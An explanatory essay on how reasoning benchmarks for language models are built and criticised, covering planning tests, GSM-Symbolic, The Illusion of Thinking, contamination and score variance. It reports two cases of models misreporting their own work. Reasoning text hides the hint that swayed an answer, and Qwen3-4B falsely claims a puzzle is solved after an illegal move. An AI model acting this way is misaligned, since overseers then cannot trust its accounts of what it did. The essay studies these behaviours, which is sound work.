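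Gemini might have recognised the problems despite the renaming. Corrêa and colleagues read its reasoning text and found that it often identified four of the eight domains from their structure. For example, it recognised Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, even though every name was a random string. It never identified the other four. If recognition explained its success, renaming should have hurt it more in the domains it didn't recognise. Its total fell from 104 to 97 in the four it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the four it didn't. Gemini could have recognised a domain without mentioning it, but these results don't suggest that recognition explained its success.

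Models need more reasoning to solve problems without familiar names. Gemini 3.1 Pro generated far more reasoning tokens on the renamed problems and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a smaller reasoning model, QwQ-32B, typically needed 15,000 to 20,000 tokens to solve a renamed Blocksworld problem. Earlier models usually answered without writing out long reasoning, which may partly explain why they failed on renamed problems.

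*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, on the same 40 Blocksworld problems with none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the names replaced. The model solved 27, 25, 19, 15 and 16 problems respectively. The problems were otherwise identical, so the differences must come from the names or from chance. The decline looks gradual, although 40 problems are too few to establish its exact shape. A gradual decline suggests that familiar names help the model, rather than simply triggering a memorised answer.

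### What else could produce the score?

A benchmark has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. This requires internal validity, which means that nothing other than that ability explains the scores. A model might instead pick up on superficial cues in the wording of the questions. *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans* (Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues, 2024) looked for such cues in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks on subjects such as law, causation and formal logic.

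They trained simple statistical classifiers to predict the right answer, mostly from counts of the words and word pairs in the question. A classifier like this can't follow an argument. To allow for lucky guesses, they measured its success by

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the share of answers it predicts correctly and Pₑ is the share it would get right by guessing. If guessing would give 50%, a classifier that gets 80% right has a κ of 0.6. The classifiers did well on several of the benchmarks and no better than chance on others.

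This shows that cues exist, but not that language models use them. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore compared the models' scores on questions the classifier got right with their scores on questions it got wrong. Models that rely on the same cues should do better on the first group. Many did, especially on benchmarks with strong cues, but there were enough exceptions that the researchers call the evidence inconclusive.

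Planning tests are much less exposed to this problem, because counting words can't produce a valid 200-step plan. But a model can sometimes succeed with a method that requires little planning. In Blocksworld, it can always put every block on the table and then build the required towers from the bottom up. The valid plan for the three blocks above does this, and Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini often did the same. This is still reasoning, since the method works on any new Blocksworld problem. But with hundreds of blocks, a problem solved this way mainly tests whether the model can keep track of where everything is. Sokoban requires more foresight, because the player can push boxes but not pull them, and a bad push may be impossible to undo. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 15 of the 45 Sokoban problems.

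Planning may not even be a single ability. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave models of up to 27 billion parameters 1,040 questions of eight kinds about planning problems. They then compared statistical models of the results. The best simple fit assumed two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, and gave each question a difficulty on each, b₁ and b₂. The chance of a right answer was

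p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. Because the formula multiplies the two parts, a strength in one ability can't make up for a weakness in the other. If the parts are 0.9 and 0.1, the chance of success is only 9%.

Larger models and longer reasoning improved performance on questions about whether an action is allowed and what it would change, but made little difference on questions about which states are reachable and what every successful plan must include. An average over all eight kinds of question would have hidden this difference. The pattern may not hold for the much larger frontier models.

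Success at one kind of planning also doesn't guarantee success at another. In *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026), models had to get from one Wikipedia page to another by following links. Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each solved fewer than 30% of the hard instances. They usually had a sensible strategy, but often went in loops after something went wrong.

Another test is whether a model can carry out a plan. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) tested four older models on 40 solvable tasks and ten impossible ones. At its best, GPT-4o solved 31 of the 40 when it wrote out a complete plan, but only 16 when it acted one step at a time and an illegal action ended the attempt. It could have solved 31 this way too by writing the whole plan first and then following it. Across all the models, agents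 checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions. In 360 attempts at the impossible tasks, the models recognised 32 times that there was no solution. A tester who recorded only whether each solvable task succeeded would have missed these last two weaknesses.

### The next plan

A model with a high average score can still fail on the next plan. If o1-preview's failures on small Blocksworld problems were independent, it would have only a 33% chance of solving 50 in a row (0.978⁵⁰). GPT-5.2's perfect score on 48 problems is compatible with a failure rate of up to 6% on similar problems. Its failure rate could be much higher on longer problems, as o1-preview's was when plans reached 20 steps.

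By contrast, a planner such as Fast Downward is designed to return only valid plans. A language model can have the same protection if VAL checks each plan before anyone uses it. The combined system may fail to find a plan, but it won't return an invalid one.

That guarantee covers only the rules in the formal description. If a description of a warehouse omits the rule that a forklift can carry only one pallet, VAL will accept a plan in which it carries two. Someone who knows the warehouse still has to check the description, just as a mathematician has to check that a formal statement in Lean matches the original problem.

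## Changing the problem to separate reasoning from recall

The renamed blocks in PlanBench are an example of a more general test for recall. The tester takes problems that a model can solve and changes something that wouldn't matter to a system that reasons, such as the names, the numbers or irrelevant details. The tester can also keep the rules the same and gradually make the problem larger. If the score drops, the tester infers that the model had recalled some of its answers.

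### What a drop can imply

Suppose a model recalls the answers to a fraction m of the original problems and solves each of the others with probability r. If the changes block recall and make no other difference, its scores will be

original score = m + (1 − m)r

altered score = r

The drop is therefore m(1 − r), where m is the share of original answers the model recalled and r is the share of problems it can solve without recall. A model that falls from 87% to 79% would have recalled 38% of the original answers (0.08 ÷ 0.21), but by the same calculation it can solve 79% of the problems without recall. Even taken at face value, a drop shows only that some of the successes came from recall.

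The condition that the changes "make no other difference" includes three unstated assumptions. The altered problems must be as hard as the originals and have only one reasonable reading, and the model must be able to answer in the required form. Two papers from Apple that reached a very large audience used this kind of test, and critics found that some of these assumptions failed in each.

### GSM-Symbolic

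GSM8K is a popular set of school arithmetic problems, public since 2021. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They generated 50 variants from each template, or 5,000 problems in all, and tested 25 models. The prompt included eight solved examples and an instruction to work step by step.

Some versions also changed the problem's length. In one template, the model must calculate the cost of a 60-minute phone call charged at $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. A harder version adds a third rate after 25 minutes, and the hardest also adds a 25% discount on bills over $10. Another version, GSM-NoOp, adds a clause that sounds relevant but shouldn't affect the answer.

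| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | One irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92% | 88.3% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |

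Changing only the names had little effect on the average score, while changing the numbers had more. Mirzadeh and colleagues took the whole pattern of results as support for their hypothesis that the models weren't capable of genuine logical reasoning and instead tried to replicate steps from their training data.

The results with extra clauses are the weakest support for this, because those problems are harder. Mirzadeh and colleagues pointed out that scores fell faster with each added clause, while the number of steps grew steadily. But a discount that depends on the total bill may well be harder to handle than another rate per minute, and they acknowledge that an added clause doesn't always add exactly one step.

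They also noted that scores on harder problems varied more from one set of 100 to the next. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) replied that this happens whether or not a model reasons. If a model solves each of 100 problems with probability p, its score has a standard deviation of √(100p(1 − p)) problems, which is 3 when p is 90% and 5 when p is 50%.

### Larger numbers and weaker evidence

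Of the 25 models, 22 scored higher on the original problems than on the variants with new names and numbers. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the models answered the same 100 originals. If those happened to be slightly easier than the variants, nearly every model would do better on them.

The numbers in the original problems were probably easier. Ivanova and colleagues examined the one template that Mirzadeh and colleagues printed as an illustration, a problem about counting toys. In the original, the total was 62 and the answer was 14. The template drew totals from 100 to 500 and answers from 85 to 200, so it could never have produced the original problem. From separate addition tests, Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would do all the arithmetic correctly 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% of the time with numbers closer to the original.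 That 4.5-point gap is most of the 5.9 points the model lost overall. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the gap was only 0.8 points. Both estimates cover a single template.

Ivanova and colleagues also checked whether chance could explain the drops. Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated each model's score on the originals as exact, although a score on 100 problems can easily be several points too high or too low. With this uncertainty included, three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants, one did significantly better, and the other 21 showed no significant difference. The results for all 25 models together were weak evidence of a decline.

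Two of those four significant results may be clerical errors. In the published table, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B each have the same scores on the variants, to the decimal place, as their instruction-tuned versions, although the two versions' scores on the originals differ by 13 to 17 points.

Mirzadeh and colleagues later conceded that their results wouldn't be significant under these statistical assumptions, which treat each answer as the toss of a weighted coin. But they rejected the assumptions. In their view, a system should solve every version of a problem if it understands the problem, and none if it doesn't. Gemma 2 9B solved some versions and failed others even when only the names changed. This inconsistency is a fair criticism of the model's reliability, but it isn't strong evidence of recall, because a system can use a valid method and still make slips.

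In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the open models to get the results for each question that a fuller reanalysis needed. When they analyzed each model separately, eight showed a significant change in performance between the original questions and the variants. The variants contained larger numbers, and after adjusting for this, four of the eight changes remained significant.

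Długosz and colleagues then tried other prompts on these eight models. The small model Phi-2 still did worse on the variants when it had to explain its solution in ordinary language, but not when it could write a short program and leave the arithmetic to a computer. It apparently struggled with calculation. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, the best explanation they found for the worse results was patterns learned in training.

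A drop can be real without being statistically significant, especially with only 100 original problems. The results of changing names and numbers are consistent with some recall in many of these models, but they don't support a general conclusion about language models.

### Five small kiwis

The irrelevant clause had a much larger effect. Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that all 25 models did significantly worse with it, and larger numbers can't explain a fall from 94.9% to 63.1%. The doubtful assumption here is that each problem has only one reasonable reading.

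In the best-known item, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

The clause about size is irrelevant, since small kiwis still count and nothing suggests that Oliver threw any away. The models answered incorrectly because school problems rarely include a number that the solver doesn't need, and "but" usually introduces an exception.

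Another item is less clear. A buyer gets ten loaves of sourdough at $9 each and ten muffins at $3 each. The question is how much more the loaves cost if the buyer plans to donate three of the loaves and two of the muffins. Mirzadeh and colleagues counted $60 as correct, since donating food doesn't change what it cost. Both o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered $39. A careful person might do the same, because the question includes the donation as a condition.

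Apple didn't release GSM-NoOp, so nobody outside the company can count the items like the sourdough one. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes an attempt to rebuild it in March 2026. The testers took 1,000 of Apple's altered problems, ten from each template, and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to add an irrelevant clause to each, which produced 945 usable problems. GPT-5.5, a model from another company, then judged whether each added clause was irrelevant and passed only 117 of the 945 problems (12.4%).

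One clause that passed, in a problem about counting children, was "4 of the boys are siblings of some of the girls". One that failed said officials had reclassified three of a basketball player's three-point baskets as two-pointers, which would change the player's points total.

The testers gave the problems to GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. On the unfiltered set, they found almost exactly the same drop as Apple had. On the 117 audited problems, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, which chance could explain. The GPT-4o result is the most informative because the testers used the version that was current when Apple's paper came out, so the smaller drop can't be due to a better model. A drop like the original 32 points would have meant about 37 extra errors on the 117 problems, but there were only about two.

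However, the filter may have removed too much. If language models all tend to treat every number as relevant, a model auditing the clauses will tend to reject the ones that expose this weakness, and the remaining problems will look easy. Opus, as a second auditor, passed 36% of the clauses, and the two auditors agreed only modestly more often than chance. The drops on Opus's larger selection were also indistinguishable from zero, but Opus could have the same weakness. A better check would be to have people solve the problems and keep those on which nearly everyone ignores the clause.

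One of Apple's own experiments is also evidence that ambiguity doesn't fully explain the smaller models' errors. Mirzadeh and colleagues put eight solved problems in the prompt, each with an irrelevant clause that the solution ignored. These examples should have made it clear how to treat such clauses, but Llama 3 8B did no better than before and a Phi-3 model did slightly worse. The replication, which didn't test those models, is good evidence that irrelevant detail alone doesn't make GPT-4o and its successors fail, but it doesn't explain why such detail made much weaker models fail in 2024.

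### Four puzzles and a collapse

Apple's second paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), made the problems harder instead of disguising them. It tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size the researchers could control, and a program checked every move.

| Puzzle | Task | How it grows |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | At least 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
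| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers along a line with one empty space | At least (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat; no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there | Depends on n and the number of seats |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks | More blocks |

They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with the ordinary model V3, using 25 samples for each puzzle and size. The ordinary versions did as well or better on the smallest puzzles, and the reasoning versions did better on medium ones. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to nearly zero. Near the size where this happened, the reasoning models began to generate less intermediate text, although most were far below their limit of 64,000 tokens.

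Shojaee and colleagues called this a "complete accuracy collapse" and concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities. Two other findings seemed to support this conclusion. Giving the models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Claude could also solve the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but not River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee's team suggested that the models had seen River Crossing less often in training because the web has fewer examples of it.

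### Running out of room

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), much of which Claude Opus wrote, was the best-known reply and appeared within days. Its main objection was that the models had no room to write out the answers. Each move takes about ten tokens, so a full solution for n disks takes about 10 × (2ⁿ − 1) tokens. Twelve disks need about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the 64,000-token limit, but thirteen need about 82,000.

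This objection was correct for the largest puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues removed all results for more than 12 disks. But the models had begun to fail at seven or eight disks, where the solution takes fewer than 3,000 tokens. Lawsen conceded this and suggested that the models cut their answers short, quoting one that broke off "to avoid making this too long". That may explain some failures, but in the cases that Shojaee and colleagues examined, the models typically made a wrong move long before the end, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks.

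*BeyondBench* (2025) includes a transcript of a failed attempt at the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes at least 127 moves. Qwen3-4B, a small model run without its reasoning mode, made 22 correct moves and then put disk 5 on top of disk 3, which the rules forbid. After 40 more moves, its output stated that all the disks had reached the target peg.

Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy on a small number of trials. This avoids the limit on length, but it's a poor test of reasoning because the program is a standard exercise that a model could easily recall.

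### Slips that add up

A more convincing explanation is that a small chance of error on each move adds up. Suppose a model uses the right method throughout and makes each move correctly 99% of the time. It will solve the puzzle with five disks 73% of the time, but with eight disks only 8% of the time, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

The actual collapse was sharper than this, since Claude was almost perfect with five disks. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that a constant error rate fits such tasks badly, and proposed a formula in which small inaccuracies build up inside the model until they cross a threshold and change a token. It has two parameters: a noise rate r, and the number of directions q in which the model could plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, the formula for accuracy a on a task of length c reduces to

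a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

The last column below shows an example in which c is the number of moves and r has the value that gives 63% accuracy with seven disks.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Chance of success, 1% error per move | Chance of success, errors building up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | over 99% |
| 6 | 63 | 630 | 53% | 98% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% | 63% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 22% |
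| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 0.6% | 6% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | under 0.01% | 1.5% |

The formula stays the same from six disks to nine, even though the last column looks like a collapse of reasoning. Raju and Netrapalli tested the full version of the formula on eight repetitive tasks, using three models and about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of the results well but failed completely on one task. They offer it as an alternative to the idea that reasoning collapses.

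Shojaee and colleagues had also considered whether the random draw of tokens caused the errors. When they set DeepSeek-R1's temperature to zero, the model failed at eight disks, one fewer than before. This rules out the random draw as the main cause, but not inaccuracies in the model's computation. If the difficulty was execution, that would also explain why supplying the algorithm didn't help, since the models probably knew it already.

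Accumulated errors explain less of the models' failure on shorter puzzles. The models also failed at Checker Jumping with four checkers of each colour, which takes only 24 moves, and giving them the algorithm didn't help either.

### Boats that were too small

Some of the River Crossing problems had no solution. With k seats in the boat, n pairs can cross only if k is at least four or n is at most 2k − 1. Shojaee and colleagues gave the boat three seats for every puzzle with more than three pairs, so those with six or more pairs were impossible. Their program marked every answer to these puzzles as a failure, even if the model correctly said there was no solution.

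They withdrew these cases from the revised paper, but argued that their conclusion still stood because the models had mostly failed at three pairs, which is solvable. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested that claim on another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable problems and ten trials of each. Gemini had little trouble with three pairs and a two-seat boat, and it reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat. It did worst with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat.

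Moving 100 pairs in a four-seat boat is easier than moving five pairs in a three-seat boat, because four seats allow a simple routine. Two pairs cross together, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is across. Every actor stays with their own agent, and 100 pairs need 197 crossings. A three-seat boat can't carry two pairs, so the solver has to split pairs up and search for a safe order.

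This helps explain why Claude could manage 31 moves of the Tower of Hanoi, which follows a routine, but not 11 moves of a small River Crossing puzzle, which requires search. River Crossing examples with 100 pairs must be very rare on the web, so if familiarity mattered most, Gemini should have done especially badly on them.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also repeated the Tower of Hanoi test, this time asking Gemini for only a few moves at a time and starting each request from the current position. Each answer was short, but Gemini still began to fail at around eight disks, so the limit on output doesn't fully explain the failures. The test doesn't distinguish weak reasoning from occasional slips, because one wrong move among the 255 required for eight disks still spoiled the attempt.

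### What survived

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same collapse on nine puzzles, with models that include Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Kimi K2. The claim that the collapse reveals a fundamental limit on reasoning has held up less well. *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* calls it a classic blunder to ignore "simple, mundane explanations" for a model's failures, and there were several such explanations for the failures in the original paper.

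Apple also didn't test any people. Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, which welcomed Apple's paper, acknowledged that many people also make mistakes with eight disks. We wouldn't usually conclude from those mistakes that they can't reason.

Later systems also went well past the supposed limit. GPT-5's valid 1,729-step plan in Corrêa and colleagues' planning test is longer than a solution for ten disks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a harness that splits the Tower of Hanoi into small subtasks and completed it with 20 disks, or 1,048,575 moves. This is a result for the harness rather than for a model alone, but it shows that a model can make the individual moves. The models of 2025 were not reliable enough to make hundreds of them in a row.

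### Why the written steps don't settle it

Shojaee and colleagues also read the intermediate text, and found that on easy puzzles the models often reached a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. Such text isn't a reliable guide to whether a model reasoned or recalled, as an experiment they cite shows. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so an accurate account would have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In the other cases, the text usually justified the answer in some other way. A model that recalls an answer could likewise produce a plausible derivation of it, and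 a reader couldn't tell that it had been recalled. The text can still help locate a mistake.

### Detecting contamination

Contamination can happen without anyone cheating, because developers train models on huge amounts of text from the web, which includes benchmark questions, their solutions, and papers and forum posts that quote them. A developer can search the training data for copies, though a search for exact matches will miss translations and reworded versions. Outsiders usually can't search the data, so they must infer contamination from scores.

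Evaluators can alter an old test, as Mirzadeh and colleagues did, or compare a model's scores on an old test and a new one written after its training ended. The new test may be harder, so the comparison needs a control. Shojaee and colleagues used human scores on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a yearly contest for strong high-school students. People did better on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 exam, which suggests that the 2025 exam was easier, but the models did worse. We would expect this if the 2024 problems had entered the training data. The result isn't conclusive, because each year has only 30 problems and some may be easier for people but harder for models.

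The two approaches detect different things. New numbers stop a model from reciting a stored answer, but not from applying a stored method. If a model has memorised how to solve the phone-call problem, it will also solve every variant, and its score won't drop. This is a success in one sense, since the method works on new problems of the same kind, but it is little evidence of how the model would handle a problem that needs a different method. A newly written test can require a different method, provided that it doesn't accidentally repeat an old problem.

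Both kinds of test also become less useful over time. Apple put the GSM-Symbolic templates and variants online in 2024, so later models may have trained on them, and a high score now is weaker evidence than it was then. Generating new numbers doesn't fully solve this, because the 100 templates stay the same. Unpublished problems avoid it until they are released.

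## Repeated runs and reproducibility

When a team reports that a model scored 47% on a test, we can ask whether the same setup would give that score again, whether another team could reproduce it from the published description, and whether the model would do equally well on other problems of the same kind. A score can pass one of these checks and fail the others. For example, a model might score 47% every time one team tests it, 40% when another team uses a slightly different prompt, and 20% on next year's version of the test.

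### Two kinds of chance

Many claims about reasoning models rest on a single year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). It has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. If a model solves a share p of n problems, the standard error of its score, meaning the typical size of the chance error, is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

When a model solves 50% of 30 problems, the standard error of its score is 9.1 percentage points, and the usual 95% interval runs from about 32% to 68%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many problems.

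Part of this error arises because the model may solve a problem in one run and miss it in the next. The rest arises because the test happens to contain these 30 problems and not 30 others. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, separate the two parts. If a model attempts each of N problems R times, the variance of its average score (the square of the standard error) is

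(B + W/R) / N

B is the variance between problems in the model's chance of success. W is the average of p(1 − p), where p is now the chance of success on a single problem. More runs shrink only the part that contains W.

Suppose two models both average 50% on problems of a certain kind. The first has an even chance of solving each problem, so B is 0 and W is 0.25. Its scores on a 30-problem test have a standard deviation of 9.1 points between runs, and averaging ten runs reduces this to 2.9. The second model always solves half of these problems and never solves the rest, so B is 0.25 and W is 0. If the test contains 18 problems it can solve, it will score 60% on every run. A tester who looked only at the reruns would think this score was exact, although it is ten points too high. Every run repeats the error because it uses the same problems. To estimate the error, the tester has to look at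 how much the results vary from problem to problem, or try new problems.

Zhou and colleagues gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems, five times with each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems, so even an unlimited number of runs would have narrowed the median model's 95% interval by only 14%. The temperature was low, at 0.3, and reruns may help more at higher temperatures.

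Zhou and colleagues found that treating five runs of 99 problems as 495 independent results makes the uncertainty interval about half as wide as it should be for a claim about new problems. With correct intervals, they couldn't tell which model was better in 12 of the 15 pairs of models ranked next to each other.

### Retesting the claimed gains

In early 2025 many groups reported improving the mathematical reasoning of small models through reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for right answers. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) examined how much scores like these depend on test settings, which they varied for up to nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters.

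| What they changed | How far scores moved |
|---|---|
| Random seed, a number that fixes the random draws of tokens | Up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and 13 on a 40-problem contest |
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | Up to 15 points |
| Top-p, which restricts the draw to the likeliest tokens | Up to 8 points |
| Hardware | Up to 8 points on AIME 2024 |
| Testing software | No change for one model, 4.5 points for another |

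Scores also fell when the researchers cut off long answers or left out the prompt format that a model had learned in training. The evidence about software is weak, because a difference of 4.5 points is only four of the 90 answers in three runs. The hardware effect is more surprising, because it persisted after averaging over several seeds. A team that follows a published description exactly can therefore get a different score because it has different computers.

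Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models under standard conditions, with ten runs of each small exam. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, did something similar with 32 runs. Both teams tested three models that different groups had trained from the same small DeepSeek model. These are the scores on AIME 2024:

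| Model | Published score | Retest by Hochlehnert and colleagues | Retest by Tu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 46.7% | 29.7% | 30.9% |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1% | 37.0% | 38.5% |
| STILL-3 | 39.3% | 34.7% | 31.5% |

All three models started from the same DeepSeek model, which scored 28.7% in the first retest. Open-RS3 had the highest published score of the three but the lowest in both retests, and almost all of its gain over the DeepSeek model disappeared. A lucky run is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because Open-RS3's published score of 46.7% is nearly four standard deviations above its average in the first retest. The settings probably differed too. Tu and colleagues warn that the published scores came from different measures and budgets, so the gaps don't show that anyone made a mistake. Some other models' scores barely changed, and a few models scored higher than their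 developers had reported.

Hochlehnert and colleagues concluded that, of the models trained this way from DeepSeek's, only DeepScaleR had improved robustly. One of their arguments is that the gains fall within the range of the starting model's single runs. That standard is too strict, because an average of ten runs varies only about a third as much as a single run. STILL-3's gain of 6 points is about 2.6 times its standard error from run-to-run variation, so it was probably real on those 30 problems. But on AIME 2025, STILL-3 gained only 1.7 points, which could easily be due to chance.

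LIMR, a model trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, is a clearer example of a gain that didn't carry over to a new exam. With training, its score rose from 20.7% to 30.7% on AIME 2024 but fell from 8.7% to 7.8% on AIME 2025. More runs of the 2024 exam would only have made the gain look more certain. Ten points is three problems, so the training may have helped with a few problems that had no counterpart in 2025.

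Gains from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model trains on worked solutions from a stronger model, held up much better. OpenThinker, for instance, scored 30.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 12.3% for its starting model, and 26.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.3%.

Even after repeated runs on the same problems, a model's likely score on other problems remains quite uncertain. The DeepSeek starting model's score had a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. By Zhou and colleagues' formula, the choice of problems adds a standard error of about 6.7 points. Averaging ten runs reduces the total standard error only from 8.3 points to 6.9.

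### Fifteen points before training

A claimed gain can also be wrong because the reported score before training is too low. *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) compared the starting scores in seven popular reinforcement learning papers with the model developers' official figures or with those in *A Sober Look*. Most of the papers had substantially understated the starting score. In several cases, the model scored lower after training than it should have scored before.

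One of the seven papers, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that a model can improve even when its training rewards don't depend on right answers. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 points, while rewarding correct answers raised it by 28.8. But the paper put the model's starting score at about 49%, and Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured it at 64.3%. Measured from 64.3%, the same final scores would be gains of about 6 points with random rewards and 13 or 14 with correct ones.

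Chandak and colleagues suspect ordinary problems with the tests, such as the wrong prompt format, an unsuitable temperature or a program that failed to find the answer in the model's text. If so, the training may have raised the model's score mainly by teaching it to present answers in the form the test expected, rather than by improving its reasoning.

A commenter on the audit objected that Chandak and colleagues had corrected only the scores from before training. A better test might also raise the trained model's score by 15 points, leaving the original gain intact. Chandak and colleagues agreed that retesting the models both before and after training would be best, but as far as they knew, the trained models hadn't been released. The commenter decided that the papers provided insufficient evidence for their conclusions. That criticism is weaker than saying the conclusions were false, and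 it is the right one because nobody had measured both scores in the same way.

Even a correctly measured gain on MATH-500 might be weak evidence of improvement on other problems. When Tu and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 80% of each problem, it reached the right answer 58% of the time on MATH-500 but never on AIME 2025, which came out after the model. The model had probably seen many of the MATH-500 problems in training. *Spurious Rewards* reported that random rewards often failed to help models from other families.

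### Thirty runs of everything

Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) made variation between runs the main subject of *ReasonBENCH*. They used six tasks: an arithmetic puzzle, programming, questions that require combining several facts, college science, Humanity's Last Exam and writing sonnets. They compared 12 models, and also ten strategies for using one small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, including asking for a direct answer, voting among several chains of thought, and searching a tree of partial solutions. They ran every combination 30 times.

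On the questions that require combining facts, the best strategy beat its nearest competitor in only 77% of paired runs, and the best model beat its own in 88%. A researcher who ran the two strategies once each would therefore have had nearly a one-in-four chance of missing the better one. With ten runs of each, the better strategy would have the higher average about 99% of the time, at least on the same questions and if the differences between runs follow a bell curve.

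The cost of the same setup also varied between runs, and higher cost didn't reliably bring better answers. DeepSeek R1 cost more than 40 times as much as GPT-OSS-120B, but its average score was 0.23, compared with 0.50. Potatmitis and colleagues count a run as a joint failure if its quality is below the median and its cost is above it. Their report that cheap methods are immune to joint failure follows from this definition, since a method that never costs more than the median can't meet the second condition. Their more useful finding is that an expensive method with a good average can still produce expensive bad runs.

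Scores varied about as much at temperature zero as at 0.7, and sometimes more. Potatmitis and colleagues suggest that the variation may come from the way providers group requests together, from other features of the computing system, or from random choices within the strategies. Better prompts raised the average score but left the spread unchanged, and more reasoning effort reliably increased only the number of tokens. In the arithmetic puzzle, however, the search strategies normally used an unreliable estimate of which partial solutions were promising, and replacing it with a perfect one made the scores both higher and steadier.

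Potatmitis and colleagues also divided the variation in individual results by source. About three-quarters came from stable differences between tasks, questions and systems, and only about 1% came from whole runs being better or worse than others. The remaining quarter or so includes answers to the same question that changed between runs. These changes partly cancel out across many questions, so a system's average can be steady even if its individual answers change.

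### When scores hold still

Some studies find very little variation. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested whether models withdraw a conclusion when new evidence defeats it. A program generated the problems from made-up words, so the models couldn't recall the answers. Eight models attempted 20 separate sets of easy problems. For five of the eight, the standard deviation between sets was less than 4% of the model's average score.

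This is stronger evidence of stability than 20 runs on one set, because the problems changed each time. But the same program generated all of them, so the result applies only to problems of that kind. Sadhu and colleagues also report that about 95% of the variation in scores was consistent across the sets. That figure depends partly on which models they tested. In their main test, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 46% and Gemma 4 12B averaged 78%. Models that far apart will keep their order even if their scores move by several points, which could easily reorder closely matched models.

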